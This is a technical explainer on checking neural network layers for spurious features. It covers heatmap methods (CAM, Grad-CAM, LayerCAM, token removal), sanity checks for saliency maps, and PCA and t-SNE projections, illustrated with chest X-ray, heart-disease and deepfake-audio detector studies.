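# Inspecting the intermediate layers of a neural network to check for spurious features: heatmaps and embedding projections

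## What the layers of a network contain and what a validator asks of them

A neural network that classifies images computes its answer in layers. Each layer calculates new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and the last layer gives a score for every possible answer. Inspecting the intermediate layers means examining the numbers they produce, usually as a picture, to find out what the answers depend on. The people who do this are often validators, who check a model before or during use and may work inside or outside the team that built it.

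Validators mostly look for spurious features, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection with the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that recognises cows well on grassland but fails when they are elsewhere. Grass had predicted the label in the training photographs, and the network had learned a shortcut, a decision rule that rests on a spurious feature. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists networks that relied on chest drains, on rulers in the picture and on the markers that tell left from right on an X-ray. Other papers use the term "spurious correlations" or, like *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), "the Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that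 seemed to do sums.

### One image on its way through a network

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network, small by present standards, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of weights that moves across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and sets any negative sum to zero. The result is an activation, the number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given input. It is high where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.

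The activations of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. The network then shrinks each map by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast between maps. This produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values.

The second layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to pixels, and three more convolutional layers follow. Each value in a deeper map is computed from a neighbourhood in the layer below, so it depends on a larger part of the photograph. For a random selection of feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine strongest activations and traced each one back to the pixels that produced it. In the second layer they found corners and coloured edges, in the third textures such as mesh, in the fourth parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth whole objects in varied poses. The nine patches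 for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common until the tracing showed that the map responded to grass in the background. A validator who suspects that a network uses pasture to recognise cows would want to know this, but it shows only that the network computes something about grass, not that the score for any class depends on it.

The convolutional part of the network ends in 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers. Two further layers combine these numbers without regard to position, and the output layer turns the result into a probability for each class. The layer just before the output layer is called the penultimate layer. An embedding is the list of all of a layer's activations for one input, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Every layer has embeddings, but those of the penultimate layer get the most scrutiny because they are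 the output layer's only input. In a convolutional layer, one can also take the activations of all filters at a single position, which describe one patch of the image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

Some evidence suggests that inspecting only the penultimate layer is too narrow. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) planted shortcuts in training data, such as a handwritten digit in the corner of small photographs that nearly always matched the photograph's class. They divided each of four network designs into six blocks and trained networks side by side in pairs. One network in each pair learned from clean data. In the other, chosen blocks learned from the doctored data while the rest stayed the same as in the clean network. They then counted the extra errors on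 clean photographs. No single block accounted for all of them. Early blocks contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late blocks mostly by losing the features that would have worked on clean data. The pattern varied a good deal with the dataset and network design, so the result doesn't identify one best layer to inspect.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, train on the rest and report the accuracy on the test set. Because the split is random, the test images resemble the training images in every respect, including accidental ones.

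In a hypothetical example, a hospital holds out 1,000 chest scans for testing, half from patients with a disease and half from patients without it. One of its machines prints a small tag in the corner of each scan. Because of where that machine stands, the tag appears on 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones, in both the training and test data. A model that relies only on the tag, labeling tagged scans as diseased and untagged scans as healthy, gets 450 scans in each group right, for an accuracy of 90%. If the tags are erased from the test scans, the model labels every scan as healthy, so its accuracy drops to 50% and it misses all 500 patients with the disease. A model that used the appearance of the lungs and was right 90% of the time would have had the same accuracy on the original test, but erasing the tags would not have lowered it.

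Collecting more scans from the same hospital would only measure the misleading 90% accuracy more precisely. Splitting the test set by the tag would expose the problem, because the tag model is right on all 900 scans where the tag and disease agree and wrong on all 100 where they don't. But a validator has to suspect the tag before making that split. Accuracy can also mislead at a clinic with no tags. If one patient in ten there has the disease, the tag model would again be right 90% of the time but miss every case.

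Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version with images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Testing on images with the same arrangement cannot show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the objects, the accuracy of their simple network fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location. They note that a convolutional network would have avoided this particular shortcut because of its design. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as on the training data.

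In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found much the same thing with real patients. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled scans reached 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from the two.

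A drop in performance between hospitals can have many causes, such as different patients or labelling, and the researchers concede that they could not separate all of them. In a more telling experiment, they drew training groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers often overlook such gaps because their test scans come from the same population as their training scans.

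### Heatmaps and projections

Inspecting a network's layers is useful in practice because data from other sources are often hard to get, and a poor score on them doesn't show which feature is at fault.

A heatmap shows where in a single input the evidence for an output lies. It scores each part of the image for importance and displays the scores as colours over the image. Any procedure that computes such scores is an attribution method, and the heatmap is also called a saliency map or attribution map. Zeiler and Fergus made theirs simply, by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell steeply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. Many later methods leave the image unchanged and calculate the scores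 from activations and weights. In the invented hospital, a bright spot over the corner of the scan would give the validator a reason for suspicion that the accuracy figure could not provide.

A projection shows which of many inputs a layer represents similarly. The validator runs perhaps a thousand scans through the network, collects each scan's embedding at one layer, and uses an algorithm such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to plot the embeddings in two dimensions, so that similar ones mostly land close together. Colouring the points by diagnosis, and then by hospital or by tag, shows which property the clusters follow. Carter and colleagues compare studying single images to inspecting one tree at a time when one wants a map of the forest. However, a projection does not show where in the images the similarity is. To find out what clustered scans share, the validator has to look at them or have a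 record of the right property to colour by.

### Four claims about one tag

Suppose the tag turns up in one of these pictures. A report to the hospital could then make any of four claims:

- The layer encodes the tag, meaning that one can tell from the activations alone whether a scan carried it.
- A heatmap falls on the tag.
- The output relies on the tag, meaning that changing the tag and nothing else changes the output.
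- The reliance will cause errors where the hospital intends to use the model.

People often say that a model "attends to" the tag, and they may mean any of these claims. The claims need different evidence, and one can hold when the next fails. In transformers, a type of network common in language and vision, "attention" has a narrower technical meaning. Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer's values for another part.

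*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers as input. Its three inner units hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. The output equals the value of the second unit, and the other two units have a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Someone inspecting the layer could read the sum of the first two numbers from it without error, but changing the first unit's value from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

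Large networks have units and directions like this too. The usual way to test whether a network encodes a property is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) objects that a probe's success is not evidence for or against the network's use of the information. Training the probe on more data does not necessarily solve this problem. In a toy transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found standard linear probes that decoded their target but failed intervention tests, even after being fitted on every possible input.

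Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured the gap between encoding a feature and using it in networks that detect fluid around the lungs. They varied how strongly the networks encoded the patient's age and how closely age correlated with disease in the training data. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with a probe estimating it to an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced for age and by 47% when they were skewed. These figures measure unequal performance across ages, which is indirect evidence of reliance on age, but they make it hard to treat the strength of encoding as a measure of use.

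A heatmap may also fail to show what the classifier relies on, because the classifier uses many feature maps and the most active one may not affect its output the most. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on a car, so its heatmap highlights the text. When they slid the grey square across the photograph, the probability of the correct class changed most when the square covered the wheel.

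To establish whether a network relies on a feature, the validator needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input or an internal activation and checking whether the output changes. This is easy for the tag, because the validator can erase it from diseased scans, paste it onto healthy ones and compare the outputs before and after. It is harder for a feature such as a patient's age, which no one can edit out of an X-ray without also changing other features.

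Showing that a network relies on a shortcut doesn't show that the reliance is harmful. A shortcut works as long as its feature correlates with the label, so a hospital that kept printing the tag for the same kinds of patients would keep seeing 90%. Zech and colleagues found that networks performed significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. In the other two, networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant loss in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop. Relying on a feature can also be appropriate. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignored a patient's sex might serve patients worse. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and where the model is used, and a validator has to settle that with medical experts.

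## Heatmaps from intermediate layers: a heart-disease model and vision transformers

Sliding a grey square over a photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus did, requires running the network again for every position of the square. Heatmaps made from a layer's activations need much less computation, because they take one forward pass to get the activations and at most one backward pass to find how the score responds to them. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the first of the best-known family of these heatmaps.

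### From CAM to LayerCAM

CAM requires a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map to a single number, a step known as global average pooling. The output layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each class. Let $f_k(i,j)$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $\bar{f}_k$ the average of that map over its $N$ positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Leaving aside any constant term, the score for class $c$ is

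$$S_c = w_1^c \bar{f}_1 + w_2^c \bar{f}_2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_1^c f_1(i,j) + w_2^c f_2(i,j) + \cdots\Big).$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, but it splits the score into one amount per position. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which gives this derivation, defines the heatmap as that amount:

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j).$$

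Suppose there are two feature maps with two positions each. The first is (4, 0), with a weight of 2, and the second is (1, 3), with a weight of −1. The heatmap is (8 − 1, 0 − 3), or (7, −3). Its average is 2, which is also the class score, so CAM accounts for the whole score at the last convolutional layer.

Most networks of the time did not end this way. Zeiler and Fergus's network has two more layers that combine all the positions, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) gets around this with gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map and uses the average as the map's weight:

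$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\Big).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class. In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ at every position of map $k$, so averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same heatmap as CAM, except that its scale differs and negative values are missing.

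In earlier layers the gradients usually differ from place to place, and averaging can destroy information. Take a feature map with just two cells, activations (4, 2) and gradients (1, −1). The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the whole map a weight of zero and shows nothing, although the score responds to both cells. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, dealt with this by giving each position its own weight:

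$$\mathrm{LayerCAM}_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}\Big) f_k(i,j)\Big).$$

For the same two cells, this gives (4 × 1, 2 × 0), or (4, 0).

The zero in the second cell also hides a negative effect, because raising that activation would lower the score. If a hospital printed a tag mainly on the scans of healthy patients, the tag might lower a network's score for disease, and a LayerCAM heatmap for disease would then stay dark over the tag. A validator can check for this by reversing the sign of the gradients, so that the heatmap highlights evidence against the class.

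### Choosing a layer

A heatmap's resolution depends on the layer it comes from. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, one cell of a pooled map stands for a block of the photograph about 4 pixels wide in the first layer and about 37 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer. Software normally enlarges and smooths the heatmap before laying it over the image, so it looks more precise than it is. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps may fail to capture small features. Jiang and colleagues combined LayerCAM heatmaps from several depths to capture both an object's rough location and its fine detail.

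The choice of layer also affects what a bright spot means. In a late layer, a bright cell roughly means that the region contains evidence for the class, such as part of an object. In an early layer, it means only that the score, after processing by all the later layers, is sensitive to some edge or texture there, and the heatmap is often scattered. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes this noise to "shattered" gradients, which vary erratically between neighbouring positions. It replaces them with weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, another way of passing a score back through a network, and its heatmaps then differed by class even in shallow layers. An early layer can therefore be worth inspecting for a small spurious feature, but its heatmap is harder to read.

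Other methods carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels:

- Plain gradients score each pixel by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their heatmaps.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.
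- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets every negative value to zero as it passes back through the network's ReLU units, which gives sharper pictures.

### Pacemakers in a heart-disease model

Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, used LayerCAM to look for a specific shortcut. Their network detects two warning signs of heart failure in ordinary chest X-rays: an enlarged left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and severely thickened ventricle walls. They used 71,589 X-rays from 24,689 patients at Columbia University's medical centre, labelled from heart ultrasound scans made within 12 months of each X-ray. On patients not included in training, the network reached an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting either condition. It also did better than each of 15 radiologists on a sample of 408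 X-rays.

The suspected shortcut was medical hardware, since patients with late-stage heart failure often receive a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or a transplant. A network that relied on spotting implants could do well but would be of little use for screening, which aims to find people with undiagnosed heart disease. The researchers had already excluded X-rays from portable machines, because the network might have learned to associate these images with sicker patients.

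They distrusted ordinary CAM because of concerns that it can give "a false sense of assuredness" that a model ignores such features. For example, a pacemaker's wires run into the heart, so a bright patch over the heart on a coarse heatmap would look the same whether the network was using the muscle or the wires. The researchers therefore made LayerCAM heatmaps at every main block of the network for all 3,667 test X-rays and looked for patterns that recurred across many images.

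In the deepest block, the heatmaps covered a broad central area of the chest that matched the outline of the heart. Slightly shallower layers gave tighter heatmaps inside that outline, often over the left ventricle. In the shallowest layers, the heatmaps varied much more between patients, though they regularly highlighted parts of the heart's edge. Some also highlighted pacemakers, but sensitivity to the heart was often stronger, and many heatmaps showed no sensitivity to implants. If the researchers had looked only at the deepest block, they would probably have missed the pacemakers.

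The heatmaps don't show whether the pacemakers drove the output. LayerCAM uses the gradient of the score, which measures the effect of a slight change in an activation, not the effect of removing a device. To test this further, the researchers searched the written reports for phrases that mention pacemakers, defibrillators and transplants. This search was 95% accurate in a manual check of 200 studies. They then trained new networks on data that excluded patients with devices, patients with transplants, or both groups. None of these networks differed significantly from the original in detecting the combined condition.

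This is good evidence that a network can do the task without implants, but weaker evidence about the original network, which might still use a pacemaker when there is one and the shape of the heart when there isn't. Testing that would require erasing the pacemaker from an X-ray and running the original network again. The search could not identify patients with sternotomy wires, which hold the breastbone together after open-heart surgery and could also serve as a shortcut.

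An image heatmap cannot show how this network uses each patient's age and sex, which it receives as numbers and combines with the image's representation at the last layer. The researchers checked these separately and found that models using only age and sex had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.59, so these two inputs alone could not account for the network's performance.

The researchers also tested the model on 8,003 X-rays from another hospital, Stanford. The AUROC for an enlarged ventricle was 0.78, close to the 0.80 at Columbia, but for thickened walls it fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The researchers suggest that the drop could be due to differences in equipment, patients, or how the ultrasound scans were read, or to less reliable labels. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, and the heatmaps do not show which of these explanations account for the drop.

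### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can also highlight the heart, or a pacemaker, for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. An edge detector, a simple image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network or training data, but its output can look a lot like a heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned.

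In the first test, they computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. They continued downwards until every weight was random, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change substantially as random weights replace the learned ones. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation heatmap by a Grad-CAM one, failed because their heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had randomised.

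Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but many pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it. When the researchers took these signs into account, the correlation with the original heatmap dropped to about zero almost immediately. A heatmap that ignores signs would have shown little change. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image's structure appears in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. This effect is strongest in pictures with black backgrounds, where most pixels have a value of zero.

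Grad-CAM's passing result also depends on how one compares the heatmaps. By SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. The network correctly classified more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

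Adebayo and colleagues offer an explanation for the resemblance to edge detectors, using a network that sums the outputs of one 3 by 3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. Across an even area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active positions and so the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random. They tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to deep networks.

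The letters on the printed hospital tag have sharp edges, so guided backpropagation would probably outline the tag even in a network that had learned nothing. A validator who relied on this method might wrongly conclude that the network uses the tag.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the test's result depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so each heatmap should mark the object its network had learned to name. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the right object, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this version of the test, and the paper finds that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.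 A likely explanation for this dependence on the images is that when a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a heatmap has little else to mark, whatever the network's weights.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the experiment and found support for part of the original result. All the methods it examined that leave gradients unmodified (guided backpropagation does not) were sensitive to the weights.

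Both findings can be true, because guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned when there are two objects to choose between and still draw a convincing outline when the network has learned nothing. A validator can't usually know in advance which situation applies, so it makes sense to run the weight-randomisation test on the model and images in question. Researchers still use the test, but sometimes conclude too much when a heatmap method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image network whose heatmaps changed when its weights were randomised, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, and they could still mark the wrong regions.

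### Attention weights and removing tokens

That network is a vision transformer. Transformers of this kind cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network then updates layer by layer. In each layer, every token collects information from the others. If $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ offers, token $i$ receives

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1 over all $j$. Since they give every patch a score, it's tempting to lay them over the image as a heatmap.

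Attention weights don't necessarily show what the output depends on, because a token's contribution also depends on the value its weight multiplies. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the weighted sum is 1, and all of it comes from the second token. Later layers may also use only part of the information a token receives. After the first layer, the token for the top left patch contains information from the rest of the image, so a large weight on it doesn't mean that the top left corner matters. A typical vision transformer also has a dozen sets of attention weights in each of a dozen layers, and these sets often differ in which tokens they weight most.

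Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, changed the input instead. They used a transformer that cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. They removed one token at a time, ran the network on the remaining 195, and recorded how far its confidence in the correct class fell:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k},$$

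where $\hat{y}$ is the confidence with all tokens and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$. This takes 197 runs per image. The 196 differences form a heatmap, and each one records the effect of an intervention.

The method resembles Zeiler and Fergus's grey square but avoids one of its problems. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so masked pixels have to be replaced with something, and the network may react to the replacement. When the researchers masked parts of some photographs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 mistook a panda for a soccer ball and a corgi for a doormat. Transformers classified the same pictures correctly when the researchers left out the masked tokens.

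To measure reliance on spurious features, they used boxes that people had drawn around the object in each picture. The average token spuriosity index, or A-TSI, divides the average influence of the tokens outside the box by the average influence of those inside it. The maximum index, M-TSI, divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside. A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object by that measure.

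They applied both measures to the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, leaving out 11,221 images whose boxes filled almost the whole picture. Three networks of the same design had learned in different ways. One trained on labelled images from the start, while DINO and MAE first learned from images without labels. All three classified 26,317 images correctly, and at least one got each of the other 12,458 wrong. Kang and colleagues report these averages:

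| Network | M-TSI, all three correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all three correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The clearest result is that DINO depended much less on the surroundings than the other two networks, even though all three have the same design. This comparison used the images that all three classified correctly. The researchers also conclude that networks generally rely less on surroundings when they classify correctly, but their figures only partly support this. M-TSI supports it overall, while A-TSI indicates the opposite for two of the three networks. For those two, even M-TSI was higher on correctly classified images when the object was large.

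M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects. If a box covers 10 of the 196 tokens and influence fell at random, the most influential token would lie outside the box in 95% of images. This may help explain why ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks had some of the highest scores. The space bar had the highest average among correctly classified images, 4.99 for the supervised network, although the rest of the keyboard is a reasonable clue to where a space bar is. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found inconsistent boxes, tiny objects and near-identical classes, as well as real shortcuts such as relying on the player to recognise a ball. The index therefore measures reliance on whatever lies outside the box, and a person still has to decide whether that reliance is spurious.

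Some of the high scores came from watermarks. Removing tokens gives stronger evidence here than a gradient heatmap would, because it shows that the network became less confident in that picture when the watermarked patch was removed. The patch also contained whatever lay under the watermark, so pasting the watermark onto other pictures would be a useful second test. The researchers also fine-tuned the three networks to classify breast masses on mammograms and found that in some images the influential tokens lay outside the breast, for example on chest fat. They present these as individual cases, which do not show how often this happens.

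To compare their method with Grad-CAM, they masked the tokens that each method ranked highest. Masking 20 tokens lowered the supervised network's confidence by an average of 0.20 when the tokens were chosen by removal and 0.11 when they were chosen by Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favours removal, their own method, because it selects tokens by the same kind of drop in confidence that the comparison measures.

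Removing one token at a time can also miss a shortcut. If the hospital's tag covers two patches and the network can recognise it from either half, removing one half changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Kang and colleagues note that their measure corresponds only to the first term of the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that also counts the effects of tokens in combination. Removing tokens in groups would catch the tag, but there are too many possible groups to try them all.

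The opposite error is also possible. In the attention example above, deleting the token with the value 0 would shift all the weight to the other token and raise the sum from 1 to 10. Deleting a token can therefore have a large effect even though the token contributed no information.

### When a position in the layer is not a place in the input

Heatmaps from a layer rely on the assumption that each position in the layer corresponds to a place in the input. The method scores the cells of a small grid, and software stretches the grid over the image as if the top left cell described the top left corner. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust" but considers it roughly justified for convolutional networks, because they preserve information about location from layer to layer.

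Even in those networks, the correspondence weakens with depth because a cell in a late layer can depend on a large part of the image. For example, something near the shoulder might contribute to the activation of a bright cell over the heart. The correspondence is weaker still in a transformer, because every token can draw on every other token from the first layer onwards. Removing tokens at the input avoids this problem because each token still represents only its own patch at that point.

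Some networks have no such correspondence. AASIST and SSL-AASIST both judge whether about four seconds of speech are genuine or synthetic. Their later stages have the same design, but they process the sound differently at the start. AASIST uses 70 fixed filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies, and its later layers have 23 units that still correspond to known frequency ranges. A heatmap over those units would show which frequencies the network responds to, and a validator could compare them with the hum of a particular recording device, for example.

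SSL-AASIST starts with a large speech model already trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. In place of the 23 frequency units, it has 42 numbers that mix information from that model and don't correspond to particular frequencies. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM would still produce a heatmap over those numbers, but nobody could tell which part of the sound a bright cell referred to.

A 2026 audit of both detectors also measured how much the output depended on these parts of the network. The auditor replaced the activations for a clip of one kind, genuine or synthetic, with those for a clip of the other kind. As a control, the auditor inserted random numbers with the same average and spread. In AASIST, swapping the activations of the frequency branch had an effect 0.312 larger than the control. In SSL-AASIST, the difference for the matching branch was 0.008. A heatmap of the SSL-AASIST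 branch would therefore have described a part of the network that hardly affected the verdict, and it would also have been impossible to translate back into sound.

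## Two-dimensional projections of a layer: handwritten digits and the activation atlas

A projection can handle the 42 mixed numbers that made a heatmap of SSL-AASIST unreadable, because it plots each embedding as a single point and no number has to correspond to a place in an image or a frequency in a sound. However, a layer often has hundreds or thousands of activations, and a flat plot can't preserve all the distances between points in that many dimensions. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP lose different information, so a validator needs to know which method produced a plot before drawing conclusions from it.

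### PCA and a marker on the third axis

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts each activation's average to centre the cloud of points at zero. It then finds the direction in which the points vary most, and the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. The plot shows each point's position along these two directions, like a shadow of the cloud cast from the angle that spreads the points out most.

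Points that are far apart in this projection are at least as far apart in the layer, but points that overlap in the projection may also be far apart in the layer. PCA has no random element, so the same data always give the same plot. Hoyt and Owen (2021) point out in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* that one can add new inputs to an existing PCA plot, whereas adding them to a t-SNE plot changes the positions of all the other points.

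PCA gives the two-dimensional projection that keeps the most variance, but a spurious feature may account for very little of that variance. Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated activations, whose variances over the invented hospital's 1,000 scans are 50, 45 and 5. The first reflects the patient's build and the second the brightness of the scan. The third depends only on the printed tag, with a value of about 2.2 for the 500 scans that have one and −2.2 for the 500 that don't. PCA plots the first two and keeps 95% of the variance, but colouring the points by tag shows tagged and untagged scans evenly mixed. Yet the output layer could give zero weight to both plotted activations and multiply the third by ten. The score would then depend only on the tag, at about 22 for every tagged scan and −22 for every untagged one.

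Rare features are even easier to miss. If a share $p$ of the inputs has a feature that shifts an activation by $d$, the feature contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. In the example, $p$ is 0.5 and $d$ is about 4.5, which gives about 5. If only 2% of scans had the tag, the tag would contribute about 0.4, although it would change the score of each tagged scan by the same amount. Plotting the third component would reveal the tag in this example, but a real layer can have hundreds of components.

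### How t-SNE groups neighbours

The method t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, largely gives up on the overall shape of the cloud and tries to keep each point close to its neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. For each point $i$, the algorithm turns its distances to the other points into similarities that add up to 1:

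$$P_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{ik}}, \qquad \text{where } w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of inputs $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ controls how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ reaches. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm finds the $\sigma_i$ that matches it. This $\sigma_i$ is smaller where points are denser. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally big in the plot, so the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how varied its members are.

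The algorithm then averages the similarities in both directions, so that every pair has one value and all the values add up to 1:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{P_{i|j}+P_{j|i}}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points. Next it gives each input a starting position $y_i$ on the plane and calculates a second set of similarities from the distances there:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

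This formula falls off more slowly with distance than the first, so points that are moderately far apart in the layer can spread out further on the plane, where there is less room. Finally, the algorithm moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of similarities differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

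Each pair counts in proportion to $P_{ij}$, so separating two close neighbours raises the total a lot. For distant pairs $P_{ij}$ is almost zero, so their exact distance in the plot has little effect on the total. Two clusters that lie side by side are therefore not necessarily more alike than two at opposite ends. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, a 2025 review, found that researchers often interpret distances between clusters despite long-standing guidance against it. They also widely use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to that task.

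The gaps between clusters can mislead too. If a point has two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and $\sigma_i$ is 1, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances puts the neighbours at 10.05 and 10.20, which are nearly the same distance, but the similarities don't change, because this multiplies the numerator and denominator of each similarity by the same factor. If the squared distances between all pairs in a dataset grow by the same amount, t-SNE treats the old and new data as identical.

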